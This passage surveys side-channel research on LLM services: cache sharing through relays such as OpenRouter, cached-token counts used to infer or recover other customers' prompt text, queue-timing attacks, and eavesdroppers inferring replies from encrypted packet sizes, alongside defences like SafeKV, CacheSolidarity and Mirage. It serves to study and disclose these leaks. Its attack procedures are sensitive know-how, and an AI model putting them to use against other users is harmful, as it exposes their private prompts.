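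Fahey contacted OpenRouter on November 14, 2025 and sent a draft of the paper a month later. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked for access to the code, which was private at the time. Fahey sent an invitation but received no response.

### Where the relay loses track of the customer

Sharing stopped when customers used their own keys, which points to OpenRouter's shared credentials as the cause. However, a customer's own key can also change which capacity serves the request and how the provider schedules and routes it. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, tried to separate these causes. (They are a different group from the one behind SpliceLeak.)

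Their basic test relies on cached-token counts. One account sends a long random prompt, then a second account sends the same prompt. If the second response reports cached tokens, the accounts share a cache. Two control requests check that caching was working at the time and that the service does not report cached tokens for unrelated text. If either control fails, the result is inconclusive. The researchers owned both accounts in every test. Timing would have been a poor way to detect sharing. In 380 of their older measurements, which they had not designed for timing, delay separated cache hits from misses with an AUC of only 0.518, barely better than guessing.

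Sun and colleagues first examined five open-source programs for running a relay: NewAPI, uni-api, MetaAPI, LiteLLM and Sub2API. An operator can configure each of them to give a customer an exclusive provider credential, but by default they all select credentials by model, group, provider or route. Three of the five repeat this selection for every request, so buying more credentials spreads each customer's prompts over more shared caches.

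In tests that placed two customers behind one credential, all five programs let one customer's request read the other's cache entries at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At Anthropic, this affects only requests that ask for caching. No valid test showed one customer reading another's entries in Gemini's automatic cache. Gemini also offers explicit cache objects, but four of the five programs rejected attempts to create them.

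The researchers then changed one part of the path at a time, including the credential and the namespace. Sun and colleagues use "namespace" for a value in the request that, like a cache salt, divides the provider's cache further. They also compared adapters, the parts of a relay program that translate requests into each provider's format.

| What differed | Accounts shared a cache | Accounts stayed apart |
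|---|---|---|
| Credential and cache salt, at a provider called directly | Same credential and same salt: 5 of 5 tests | Different salt: 5 of 5; different credential: 5 of 5 |
| Owner of the credential, on OpenRouter | OpenRouter: 5 of 5 | Each customer: 5 of 5 |
| Credential that a relay picked from a pool of two | Same credential: 3 of 3 | Different credentials: 3 of 3 |
| Adapter within Sub2API | General OpenAI adapter | Grok adapter, which derives a salt from the customer's key |
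| Second relay behind the first | Second relay overwrote the customer's identity: 1 of 1 | Second relay passed it on: 1 of 1 |

The samples are small, but the results split completely between the two conditions in every comparison. The researchers assigned conditions at random only in the first comparison. With five tests against five, a complete split in either direction would occur by chance in 2 of 252 possible arrangements, a p-value of 0.008. The main evidence for a common cause is that the results agree with the programs' source code, which the researchers had used to predict where each path would lose the customer's identity.

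Sub2API separated customers on one path and mixed them on another, so people choosing a relay can't judge its safety by the name of the software it runs. Even if the operator is careful, a second relay further along the path may replace the customer's identity with its own and so remove the protection.

The pool result may help explain irregular findings elsewhere, such as the 4.8% hit rate that Fahey measured for OpenAI. If a relay spreads its customers over many credentials, two accounts share a cache only when they happen to use the same credential. This could produce a low hit rate, but neither study could determine how OpenRouter assigns its credentials.

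Calling a provider directly did not always keep caches separate. Sun and colleagues tested three unnamed providers without a relay. At one, two teams that used the same conversation identifier saw 832 cached tokens above a background of 128. The researchers did not vary the identifier, so they report this only as an association.

### How widespread sharing was on OpenRouter

OpenRouter reports more than 10 million users and over 200 trillion tokens a month. To avoid picking only models likely to leak, Sun and colleagues took every eligible closed chat model that appeared in OpenRouter's daily top 50 between July 26 and August 1, 2026. This gave 28 model labels, the names customers use to select a model.

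Of the 28 labels, 12 had at least one route on which one account could read another's cache entries. One label showed separation on the route the researchers tested, 11 gave inconclusive results, and the researchers did not test the other four with their final method. The 12 labels carried 33.7% of the 28 labels' token volume and 7.1% of OpenRouter's total volume.

These percentages measure how popular the affected models were, not how much traffic was exposed, because a label can have several routes and some customers use their own keys. All the tests used the same pair of accounts, which might share a credential where another pair would not. Still, 12 of the 13 labels with a clear result showed sharing, more than half a year after Fahey had reported the problem to OpenRouter.

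The researchers also found four relays run by other operators on NewAPI or Sub2API. Three of them let one account read another's cache entries, but the two that ran Sub2API did so in only 2 of 9 and 1 of 8 valid tests. Two more services, whose software the researchers could not identify, shared caches in both directions. Sun and colleagues are withholding these relays' names while they notify the operators.

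For most customers, the practical consequence is membership inference. A company could check whether someone is using its confidential system prompt, or whether a supposedly leaked prompt is genuine. Minimum lengths for caching offer little protection, because coding agents such as Claude Code and Cursor place long public instructions before the user's request. The researchers examined 17 sets of these instructions. All exceeded 1,024 tokens, and 15 were the same for every user.

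### Recovering unknown words through a relay

On one live relay, Sun and colleagues also recovered text that the attacking account did not have. The text was a sequence of eight words, each drawn from four words that the attacker knew, so there were 4⁸ = 65,536 possible sequences (16 bits). The researchers fixed the sequence in advance and submitted it from a second account of their own, after a long passage that the attacker also knew.

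The route led to one of xAI's Grok models, and the cached-token count rose by exactly one when a guess matched the next word. The attack identified all eight words correctly in 128 requests. Storing the target and repeating the whole procedure without the target took another 130. All four candidates scored the same in the repeat, so the earlier signal must have come from the victim's text rather than the attacker's own guesses. Token counts and this control overcame the two obstacles that had stopped Gu and colleagues in 2024.

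The result proves that reconstruction through a commercial relay is possible, but it came from a single run under favourable conditions. Two live runs with eight candidate words per position had to stop because one response in each lacked the expected cache entry, although the correct word had stood out at all seven positions tested before that. Recovering eight words from a 2,048-word list by the same procedure would take 98,370 requests. About half of these are for repeating the procedure without the victim, and an attacker who accepted more errors could send fewer. Sun and colleagues found no live service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text, and they did not try to extract natural language or real credentials.

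How much an attacker can learn depends on how precisely the service reports cached tokens. In tests of 11 Grok models on one relay, the reported count reflected every additional token for one model, did so only under some conditions for four, and rose in blocks of 128 for two. Results for the others were irregular or incomplete. In a local simulation with the 2,048-word list, an attacker who already knew the preceding words could identify the next one at all 192 test positions when counts were exact. The attacker succeeded at about half of the positions when counts were rounded down to multiples of two, and at 16 or 17 when they were rounded down to multiples of eight. Rounding reduces the leak but does not eliminate it, because a correct guess still changes the reported count when it brings the true count to the next multiple.

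OpenAI rounds the cached-token count it reports down to a multiple of 128 on models before GPT-5.6. On newer models the count is exact, but a request can reuse an entry only up to a breakpoint, which is where an earlier request saved its prefix, usually at the end of a message. An attacker would therefore have to guess whole messages instead of single tokens. A customer who puts a known document in one message and the question in another is no better protected against membership inference, because an attacker who has the document can guess that whole message.

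### More customers than compartments

The safest way for a relay to avoid this problem is to give every customer a compartment that the provider keeps separate, such as an organisation or workspace. Sun and colleagues argue that large relays cannot get enough of these compartments. If a relay has more customers who do not trust one another than it has compartments, at least two customers must share one, however carefully the operator configures the software.

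D is small at the providers examined. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and creates additional API organisations only on request. Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation, which share an overall rate limit. Anthropic's *Workspaces* explains how to create them automatically, but the cap still applies. Some relays resell access to consumer subscriptions, usually in breach of the provider's terms. These relays have the least choice, because each subscription account is a single compartment.

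A relay that cannot separate all its customers can still greatly reduce their exposure. Suppose it spreads 1,000 customers evenly over 100 workspaces. Each customer then shares a cache with nine others instead of 999, and only 4,500 of the 499,500 possible pairs of customers, or 0.9%, share a cache. But a cache hit then reveals more about who sent the text, because the sender must be one of only nine other customers. Sun and colleagues therefore advise operators to treat a leak within a small group as more serious than one within a large group.

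The counting argument shows only that customers must share cache compartments. Whether one customer can learn anything about another also depends on how requests are routed, how long cache entries last, and whether the customer can detect a cache hit.

### A cache salt for every customer

If compartments are scarce, the relay needs another way to carry the customer's identity to the provider's cache. The remedy that Sun and colleagues propose is a salt that the relay computes for each customer:

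salt = first 128 bits of HMAC(K; customer, model, provider, policy version)

HMAC is a standard function that combines data with a secret key, here K. Only the relay knows K, so customers cannot work out one another's salts. The chance that any two of N customers receive the same salt is at most N²/2¹²⁹, or about 10⁻²⁵ for ten million customers.

The salt must accompany every cache lookup and every write. If a retry, a fallback to another provider or a second relay dropped it, customers could reach each other's cache entries again, so the relay should refuse a request if it cannot confirm that the salt will arrive. Letting customers choose the salt is not enough, because in the researchers' tests an attacker who chose the same value as the victim could read the victim's entries again.

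They tested the remedy with NewAPI and a real OpenAI model. When two customers shared a credential, one could read the other's entries in three of three trials, and a forged value gave the same result. With the relay's own salt, this happened in none of three trials, and each customer could still reuse their own entries. The evidence is narrow because the test covered only one program and one provider. It also depended on a request field that OpenAI documented at the time as a way to steer routing, without promising that it would keep customers' caches separate. Fahey had warned that such a field only makes sharing less likely, because requests with different keys can still reach the same server.

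OpenAI has since changed its description of this field, prompt_cache_key, and now says that different values separate cache reuse between groups of requests and help prevent customers from probing for one another's cache hits. "Help prevent" is weaker than the promise OpenAI makes for organisations, but relays now have a documented option that they lacked when Sun and colleagues took their snapshot in August 2026.

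Separation costs money because customers can no longer share cached text that is not secret, such as a coding agent's standard instructions. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost by replaying 5,713 requests, each made by adding text from public chatbot conversations after the instructions of one of five agents. Giving each customer a separate cache raised the modelled cost to 2.29 to 3.14 times that of a fully shared cache. When the salt took effect only after the public instructions, customers could still share those instructions but no private tokens, and the cost rose by 1.7 to 2.5%.

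Those low figures depend on the operator knowing exactly which text is public. User settings, retrieved documents and anything inserted into a template have to count as private. The split between public and private text must also fall on a boundary between cache blocks, since a block containing both would expose the first private tokens. The replay used typical prices rather than one provider's, and it left out the cost of refused requests.

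OpenAI's key does not offer this split because it applies to a whole request. Two customers with different keys therefore cannot share even identical instructions, and a relay that used the key would face a cost closer to that of full separation. The relay could instead write the salt into the prompt as visible text, right after the public part. This works with any prefix cache and adds about 17 to 24 tokens, but the model has to read a string of meaningless characters. In local tests, two versions of such a marker reduced the number of correctly completed tasks from 100 out of 100 to 79 and 85. A pilot of 48 requests to a commercial model found no loss caused by the marker alone.

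Sun and colleagues found that none of the providers they measured offered API customers a cache salt with a security guarantee. Some other services do. W&B, which hosts open models, lets customers control cache isolation with a salt, and Fireworks has its isolation key. Bifrost, another relay program, passes a caller's cache key to Fireworks as that isolation key, which protects customers from one another only if they cannot choose the same value. Tinfoil, an inference service, comes closest to the proposed remedy. Its router combines the customer's authenticated identity with a secret from the customer's software, and a request can reuse a cached prefix only if both match.

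## Can a provider share a cache between customers and hide the hits?

The simplest defence is to give each trust domain its own cache salt, so that tenants in different domains never match each other's entries. The extra computation is trivial. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) measured it at 1.3 microseconds per request, compared with 32.8 milliseconds to generate the first token for a fully cached prompt.

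Engines that store prefixes in a tree, as SGLang does, can instead give each tenant a separate tree. Semantic caches match texts by similarity, and a salt does not make two questions less similar, so the operator has to divide the index of stored replies between tenants.

### What separate caches cost

How much reuse tenants lose with separate caches depends heavily on the workload. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares reuse within and between users in three public datasets. In one set of chatbot conversations, the reuse rate was 25% between users and 7% within them. In a set of longer conversations, it was 9% between users and 31% within them. In a collection of standard task prompts, all reuse was between users, at a rate of 63%. Separate caches raised TTFT by 2.3 to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter Llama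 model and by 8.3 to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) reports a larger penalty of 44 to 46% in median TTFT on a 14-billion-parameter model. The penalty grows when the server is busy, because recomputing the same text for every tenant lengthens the queue. When 64 tenants shared one long prefix and the server was close to capacity, separate caches raised TTFT from 542 to 1,858 milliseconds.

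These experiments used workloads with a lot of overlap between users. In Alibaba's cloud records, however, almost all hits were on text that the same user had sent earlier, so separate caches would have added little computation. Separate caches add a lot of computation mainly when many customers send the same long text. Several research groups have therefore tried to keep this sharing while preventing the leak.

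### Sharing only text that looks harmless

SafeKV, built on SGLang by Chu and colleagues, marks every new block as private. A background process then checks the text in up to three stages. Pattern rules detect items such as email addresses and card numbers, and a small Llama model checks for less obvious cases. If the small model's result is uncertain, the large model that serves the customers classifies the text. Fewer than 8% of requests needed this last stage. Other tenants can reuse a block only after it passes. SafeKV reached up to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches and removed up to 40.58% of the TTFT overhead that separation causes.

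The attacker in this threat model can open many accounts and time every token of the replies. SafeKV's protection depends on the privacy check, and Chu and colleagues give the probability that a private block becomes shareable as

P = a₁ · a₂ · a₃

where each factor is the share of private texts that one stage misses among those the earlier stages missed. The rules alone caught about 38% of private texts and the small model was about 97% accurate, so roughly 0.62 × 0.03, or 2%, would get past both. On long prompts where privacy depends on context, the small model's accuracy fell to about 50%, and the same calculation gives 31%. The large model could catch most of these, but it sees them only if the small model is unsure, so a confident mistake goes straight into the shared cache.

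SafeKV also monitors how tenants reuse shared blocks and can make a block private again. But Chu and colleagues contradict themselves about the trigger, describing it in one place as an unusually high number of users per hit and in another as an unusually low number.

*CachePrune* (2026) applies a similar check to smaller pieces of text. Once a reply is complete, a detector marks the sensitive tokens in the prompt, and the system stores the remaining segments for other requests. The system can therefore still reuse the text that follows a customer's name in the middle of a prompt. It also marks entries that the engine must recompute to preserve reply quality.

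Addagada's design, KVGov, adds each tenant's salt only after the prompt's shared opening. Sun and colleagues estimated the cost of the same split for relays. On an A100 GPU, a 2,119-token prompt took 149.6 milliseconds with none of it cached and 32.8 with all of it cached. Addagada estimates that sharing only the first 2,000 tokens would take 41.2 milliseconds, which keeps 93% of the time saved by full caching. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate drops to 63%. Both estimates are extrapolations, and vLLM does not yet let an operator start a salt partway through a prompt.

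Addagada argues that a shared opening gives an attacker no useful signal because every tenant who uses it produces the same hits. That is reasonable for a public template, but a hit on a company's confidential instructions shows that someone is using them, and Addagada lists such instructions among the things worth stealing.

### Reacting to suspicious behaviour

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) tracks who reuses a text and ignores what the text contains. The system records the owner of each cached block. Suppose one customer's prompt is a common template followed by a patient's name, and a second customer sends the template with a different name. The second customer gets a hit on the template, and the system flags the last block the two prompts share. When a third customer sends the template with a guessed name, reuse stops at the flagged block. The engine computes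 the rest from scratch even if the guess is right, so the reply is slow either way.

This check adds 0.007 milliseconds per request. Compared with isolating users, CacheSolidarity achieved up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency. On average over five workloads, it stayed within 5 to 10% of unrestricted sharing. The researchers built the workloads from real chatbot prompts, arranged to overlap by different amounts. The advantage over isolation disappeared when users repeated only their own text.

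CacheSolidarity's formal guarantee does not cover a secret in the first block of a prompt. It also does not cover an attacker whose first guess is correct, because the system flags a block only after someone else has reused it. Pennas and colleagues estimate that CacheSolidarity protects 96% of prompts with private information in four datasets. SafeKV's code is not public, so they built their own version, which protected 97% but missed hints such as "I pick up insulin weekly". CacheSolidarity can protect such hints because it does not need to recognise them.

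The 96% figure applies to an attacker who has to guess missing words. The rival with a copy of the merger agreement gets every word right on the first try. CacheSolidarity helps against this kind of membership inference only if another user has already reused the text and triggered the flag.

Mirage, Yan and Zhang's system, lets every request use the shared cache but sometimes delays the reply. It counts how many different continuations each user has tried after a sensitive opening. Reconstruction requires many such attempts, whereas an ordinary user makes few. By default, Mirage allows one continuation at full speed. If the user quickly tries another, the gateway holds back replies for that opening until they look like cache misses:

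observed TTFT = max(actual TTFT, Q)

Here Q is a high estimate of the current miss time, based on the slowest 3% of recent misses plus a margin. The gateway delays the whole stream by the same amount, which leaves the gaps between tokens unchanged. It also randomises the order of replies that arrive together, which removes the signal that PromptPeek and OptiLeak use. After two quick attempts, the user must stay idle for about 138 seconds before full speed returns.

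On the 14-billion-parameter model, Mirage reduced the success rates of three attacks: Early Bird from 92.4% to 0.2%, InputSnatch from 59.4% to 0.4%, and OptiLeak from 68.8% to zero. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, a first request for a sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, and the same request during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Because the GPU never waits, time to first token (TTFT) with 64 tenants near capacity was 611 milliseconds, close to the 542 milliseconds without a defence.

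Mirage has difficulty distinguishing an attack from ordinary demand for a popular document. When all users drew on one allowance, it delayed 93% of legitimate requests for a shared text. In a simulation, giving each account its own allowance removed these false alarms, but an attacker then gets another free guess with every authenticated account.

### Where the saved time goes

These defences all define a leak by what happens to the request that hits the cache. Sun and Xiao studied how the time saved by a hit affects other requests. Because the engine never idles while work is waiting, every request queued behind the hit finishes earlier by the full saving. On an otherwise idle vLLM server, a hit on 1,024 tokens made each waiting request finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

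A much smaller saving can have a larger effect if it moves a later request into an earlier step. On the L40S GPU that Sun and Xiao used, skipping 16 tokens could bring that request forward by about 156 milliseconds.

An attacker can therefore submit the suspected text and time their other requests in the same queue instead of the reply to that text. Those other requests need not contain any of the victim's text. If the provider delays the reply to hide the cache hit, the GPU still finishes that work early, so the other requests still finish sooner.

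A hit can also leak through shared memory, for example by changing which other entries the engine evicts. It might also leak through the hardware, because a GPU that has just been idle runs its next steps faster.

### How well the queue reveals a cached text

Sun and Xiao measure leakage by one-shot advantage, which describes how well an attacker does with a single attempt:

advantage = P(answers "cached", given that it is) − P(answers "cached", given that it is not)

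An attacker who detects 99% of cached texts and wrongly reports 1% of uncached texts as cached has an advantage of 0.98. Random guessing gives 0, and a perfect test gives 1.

The advantage measures membership inference, but a low value also limits what an attacker can learn about unknown text. For example, if an attacker is choosing among four equally likely texts that differ in one segment, and the provider uses prompt content only to look up cache entries, an advantage of at most 0.01 raises the attacker's chance of picking the right text from 25% to at most 26.5%.

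To simulate normal traffic, the researchers replayed a public record of requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud on one vLLM instance with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At up to half the server's capacity, their attack had an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. But the TTFT of the reply to the suspected text gave an advantage of at most 0.19 for 1,024 tokens at a quarter and half of capacity, because waiting times varied too much.

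An earlier version of the attack was less reliable on 256-token texts, with advantages from 0.50 to 0.94. Sun and Xiao corrected a flaw, finalized the new design before collecting more data, and then repeated the experiment with the same parameters. Both later runs reached an advantage of 0.98.

An attack with a high advantage can still report many false matches if few of the texts it checks are in the cache. In these runs, the attack wrongly reported a match once in 782 trials, which puts the true false-positive rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. Suppose an attacker checks 10,000 texts, of which 100 are in the cache. With near-perfect detection and a false-positive rate of 0.61%, the attacker gets about 100 correct matches and 60 false ones, so about 62% of the reported matches are right. If only one text in 1,000 is in the cache, that share drops to 14%.

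At the measured rate of one error in 782, about 89% of positives would be right in the first case. Under conditions closer to a real service, behind an encrypted proxy and with the attacker's software on a different machine, the false-positive rate rose to between 2.5 and 2.9%, so only about a quarter of positives would be right. Like the check for known documents on DeepSeek's service, the attack is most useful to someone who already has good reason to suspect a text.

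The attack also needs a short interval in which few other customers' requests arrive. At three quarters of capacity, the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98, mainly because other traffic had pushed the victim's text out of the cache. The shortest text the attack can detect grows with the number of tokens an engine handles per step. On a newer GPU with a larger default per-step token limit, the advantage for a 1,024-token text was at most 0.45.

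Sun and Xiao did not test any commercial service, and they do not know what budgets, routing or retention those services use. Their results cover only membership and do not show that anyone can reconstruct an unknown prompt from the queue. They also tested setups with several machines, where the outcome depends on how the router distributes requests.

### What published defences leave readable

Gu and colleagues suggested in their audit of commercial services that providers delay hits to look like misses, which would still save GPU time. Sun and Xiao tested an ideal version, in which nothing about the hit request itself differs from a miss. A single attempt still gave an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang.

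Random delays on every reply work only if they are very long. Addagada added noise with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, which almost eliminated a timing attack in a simulation where every hit took 5 milliseconds and every miss took 50. Against the queue attack, the same noise left an advantage above 0.98 for hits of 1,024 tokens or more, because an attacker with several requests in the queue can average their times and cancel out most of the noise. To reduce the advantage to 0.1, the average delay had to be 9 to 16 times the time shift caused by the hit. That added 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every reply, far more than a cache hit saves.

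For designs that restrict what tenants share, Sun and Xiao's argument is simpler. Whatever remains shared is as readable as before.

| Design | What tenants can still share | What the attacker observes in its threat model | What remains readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeKV | Blocks that pass the privacy check | Timing of the attacker's own replies | Any text that passes the check |
| CachePrune | Segments without sensitive tokens | Whether the attacker's own request reused stored entries | Retrieved documents |
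| KVGov | The opening template | TTFT of the attacker's own requests | The template |
| CacheSolidarity | Text up to a flagged block | Which parts of the attacker's own request hit | The first reuse by another user (advantage 0.98) and the flags (0.97 to 0.98) |

Of these four systems, Sun and Xiao ran only CacheSolidarity's code. Its flags turned out to be a new side channel, because a flag's position depends on what the victim sent and determines how much of a later request the engine can reuse.

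CacheSolidarity also has an optional component that turns protection off when hits and misses have similar TTFTs, as they do on a busy server. The queue results suggest this is unsafe, because the attack still worked at loads where hits and misses were almost indistinguishable by TTFT. The component is missing from the public code, and Sun and Xiao did not test it. They kept protection on throughout.

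Sharing only public documents does not solve the problem either, because the user's private question determines which document the system retrieves. In a test with 48 Wikipedia articles split into 429 passages, an attacker had to determine which of four passages the system had retrieved for a victim's question. The attacker was right 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. The attacker knew when the victim had asked, which made the task easier.

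### A benefit that customers notice is also a signal

Sun and Xiao prove that the problem is not limited to particular defences. A tenant sees only its own replies, including their content, timing and price. If another tenant's cached text improves any of these, the first tenant could in principle detect the improvement and infer that the text was cached.

The proof replaces one customer's text at a time. Suppose k other accounts hold a text, and the one-shot advantage is at most e. Replacing the text in one of those accounts with random tokens can change the probability of anything a tenant observes by at most e. After k replacements nobody else holds the text, so the tenant can no longer benefit from it, and the total change is at most k · e. If the tenant's utility has a range of R, then

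average gain from the others' text ≤ R · k · e

For example, suppose utility is response time with a limit of R = 10 seconds. If k = 5 and e = 0.01, sharing can save the tenant at most 10 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.5 seconds on average. If e is zero, the average saving is zero, however the provider uses what it knows about its customers.

The limit is tight for rare texts and loose for common ones. If 1,000 accounts hold the text, the formula gives 100 seconds, more than the whole 10-second range, so it rules nothing out. A provider could therefore borrow an idea from cloud storage and share a text only after a secret, random number of accounts have sent it, but Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker with enough accounts could reach that number alone.

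The theorem covers only tenants that stay within ordinary rate limits. It is an open question whether a provider could pass savings on to much larger customers while hiding those savings from everyone else.

### What it would take to hide hits completely

A provider can still keep the savings for itself. In Sun and Xiao's design, the engine runs alongside a simulated copy of its scheduler. The copy treats every hit on another account's text as a miss and calculates when each step would have ended. The real engine skips the cached work but waits for the simulated step to end before it continues, and it releases every reply, error and bill at the simulated times. Customers see exactly what they would see with separate caches. The saved work becomes idle GPU time, which may reduce the provider's electricity use.

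The proof that this leaks nothing covers only one instance. It assumes that the provider fixes in advance an upper limit on how long each kind of step can take, and that replies leave at exactly the right moment. It also assumes that the output for a request depends only on that request, but in vLLM rounding can vary with the other requests in the batch. The proof excludes mixture-of-experts models, whose step times depend on the text because different tokens use different parts of the network.

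Small timing errors can reveal cache hits. In a test that ran only a model's matrix multiplications, a safety margin of 2% on each step still left an advantage of 0.55, because the GPU ran faster after a pause. A margin of 5% appeared to remove the signal, but in a repeat with slightly different calibration, the advantage was between 0.19 and 0.57 at margins of 3, 5 and 7%.

The waiting also reduces capacity. Since the provider never knows exactly how long the skipped work would have taken, it must add a short pause to every step that might contain a hit, whether or not one occurs. A full step on the L40S took about 156 milliseconds. If the provider knows this duration to within 0.13%, the pause is about 0.2 milliseconds. A 1,024-token hit saves 68 milliseconds once, and the pauses use that up after roughly 340 steps, or a little over 50 seconds of continuous prefill. With an uncertainty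 of 16%, they use it up in less than half a second. More frequent hits offset more of the pauses, but only the provider benefits from the hits.

An older type of timing defence releases replies on a schedule predicted from public information. On an idle server, its most cautious version kept the attacker's advantage below 0.1 for texts of 1,024 and 4,096 tokens. But replies to requests that hit the cache arrived 10 to 12 milliseconds later than with separate caches, so customers would have been better off without sharing.

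### What Mirage's proof covers

Yan and Zhang describe Mirage as a provable defence that keeps the performance benefits of sharing. Their proof concerns a different observer from Sun and Xiao's theorem, which it seems to contradict. Mirage's proof covers the reply to a guess about a sensitive text after the system has started to delay such replies, while Sun and Xiao's covers everything that a group of ordinary accounts can observe afterwards, including the timing of unrelated requests.

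Mirage's guarantee is also conditional. It assumes that the system recognises the text as sensitive and counts all guesses together, that the gaps between tokens reveal nothing beyond what TTFT does, and that the TTFT distributions for hits and misses differ by at most a small amount δ. Each delayed reply then reveals at most δ bits. For a secret with H bits of uncertainty and N guesses at full speed, each revealing at most one bit, near-certain recovery takes at least about

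N + (H − N) / δ

guesses. With H = 20, N = 1 and δ = 0.06, that is about 318.

Yan and Zhang calculated the value of 0.06 from a measurement on the smallest of three models, where a classifier that tried to distinguish delayed hits from misses reached an AUC of 0.53 (2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.06). On the 14-billion-parameter model, their best classifier reached 0.63, which raises δ to 0.26 and lowers the minimum number of guesses to about 74. They acknowledge that a better classifier would raise δ further.

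Both mathematical results can therefore be true, but Sun and Xiao's conflicts with the broader claim that Mirage bounds timing leakage while other customers keep the benefit of sharing. Mirage leaves the scheduler unchanged and lets the GPU continue at full speed, so a cache hit still allows requests further back in the queue to run earlier. Yan and Zhang's threat model lets attackers observe all their own requests, but the proof does not cover unrelated ones, which Mirage would normally release without delay. Neither paper tests the queue attack on Mirage, though Sun and Xiao's result for the ideal disguised hit implies that it should work there.

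An attacker who only wants to check for a known document may not need the queue attack, because Mirage by default answers the first attempt at full speed. An operator can change this setting, but a legitimate first request then takes 417 milliseconds instead of 150. Mirage is still useful against attacks that reconstruct unknown text. In tests it stopped three published attacks almost completely, and nobody has shown that the queue attack can recover unknown text.

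Sun and Xiao recommend a separate salt for each trust domain wherever customers need isolation, with the boundary supplied by whichever layer has that information. They say a provider that still wants to share a cache across these boundaries should make sharing an explicit option and state how much it may leak.

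## What can someone watching encrypted traffic learn from the way tokens arrive?

The cache attacks require an account on the victim's service and a cache or queue shared with the victim. A network eavesdropper does not need the shared cache. An internet provider, a café's Wi-Fi operator or anyone who controls a router on the path can record the encrypted packets between a user and an LLM service. This observer cannot read the text but can see the size, direction and arrival time of every packet.

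Encryption does little to hide size. For TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation as

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where C is a small constant. If the server sends a reply in one piece, the observer learns roughly how long it is. If the server streams the reply, the observer gets a size and a time for each of perhaps several hundred pieces.

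### Word lengths in a streamed reply

*What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) showed how much message sizes alone can reveal. Many assistants at the time sent each token as soon as the model produced it. Some sent it in its own message, so the message's size revealed the token's length. Others sent the whole reply so far, so the difference in size between successive messages revealed the length of the new token. Ten of the 15 services studied, including ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Claude, had this weakness, and three more possibly did.

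The sentence "I need more details about your rash." has token lengths of 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 1, counting the space before each word. Many other sentences have the same sequence. Even two blanks, one for a four-letter noun and one for a five-letter noun, can be filled in almost 800,000 ways. Weiss and colleagues therefore trained language models to translate sequences of lengths into likely English, using the previously recovered sentence as context. They trained these models on replies from GPT-4, so the models also learned GPT-4's stock phrases. For the sentence about the rash, the attack produced "some details" instead of "more details", which has the same lengths and nearly the same meaning.

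The attack reconstructed 27% of replies accurately and inferred the topic of 53%. An earlier preprint gave 29% and 55%, but its detailed results show that those figures describe only the first sentence of a reply. For whole replies, Weiss and colleagues inferred the topic in 38% of cases, came very close to the meaning in about 5% and close to the exact wording in about 1%. A first sentence often restates the question, so it alone can reveal what the user asked. But the test for a correct topic was lenient enough to accept a sentence about alcohol and sleep patterns as a match for one about alcohol and liver function.

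The researchers told vendors about the attack before publishing. Cloudflare responded by adding a string of random length to each streamed token, as it explains in *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products*.

### What speculative decoding adds

Padding each token hides its length but not how many tokens the model produced at once. With speculative decoding, that number depends on how predictable the text is. In the earlier example, the support assistant's reply grew by four tokens in one step, whereas a less predictable passage might have grown by one. The observer sees a larger packet if the server sends a step's tokens together, or a burst of small packets if it sends them separately. The sequence of counts, such as 4, 1, 1, 3, roughly shows how predictable each part of the reply was.

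In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr (2024) used the gaps between packets to infer what users were asking about. They first tested open-source models with five techniques that generate predictable text faster, including speculative decoding. An observer who knew that the user would ask for either 50 random numbers or the first 50 numbers in order could almost always tell which. In a harder test, the observer had to decide whether a conversation was about medical symptoms or programming. After several exchanges, accuracy was between 89.5% and 99.8%, depending on the technique.

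On commercial services, Carlini and Nasr could see that speed varied with content, but not which techniques were in use. The June 2023 release of GPT-4 answered easy and hard requests equally fast, while the April 2024 release of GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests twice as fast as hard ones. The two-request test succeeded 94.7% of the time on GPT-3.5 but only 60% of the time on Claude 3 Opus, because the Opus server sometimes put several tokens in one packet, which obscured when each token arrived. Using packet sizes to estimate the number of tokens in each packet raised accuracy on Opus to 100%.

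They also tested the ChatGPT website, using both sizes and times. From a single reply, they distinguished medical from programming questions with 79% accuracy on GPT-4 and 82% on GPT-4o. They identified which of ten languages the model was writing in about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Such classifiers can go out of date. One that worked well on GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing after about a month, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model. The classifiers for Claude kept working.

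A stronger attacker, such as a company whose product sends a user's private text to another company's model, can add text to the victim's requests but still cannot read the replies. Carlini and Nasr showed that such an attacker can choose questions that a small draft model tends to get wrong and the main model gets right, so the speed of the answer depends on a secret in the prompt. On an open-source system with speculative decoding, the best question let the attacker correctly tell 97% of the time whether a secret number began with a given digit. The paper mentions phone and credit card numbers as possible targets, but this test used secret numbers from 1 to 1,000.

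### Picking a question from a list

Packet sizes were a much steadier signal than the time between packets. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical medical chatbot that answers a known set of 50 questions. The observer records the packet sizes for each question several times, then tries to identify which one a patient has asked. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

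The researchers tested four forms of speculative decoding at four settings of temperature, which controls how much the wording of replies varies. REST drafts from a store of existing text, BiLD uses a smaller model, and LADE reuses word sequences that the model itself has generated. At a temperature of 0.3, where replies vary little, accuracy was 100% for REST, 95.2% for BiLD, and 91.6% for LADE. It was 77.6% for the fourth, EAGLE, which ran on a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. At a temperature of 1.0, REST's accuracy hardly changed, but EAGLE's fell to 24%.

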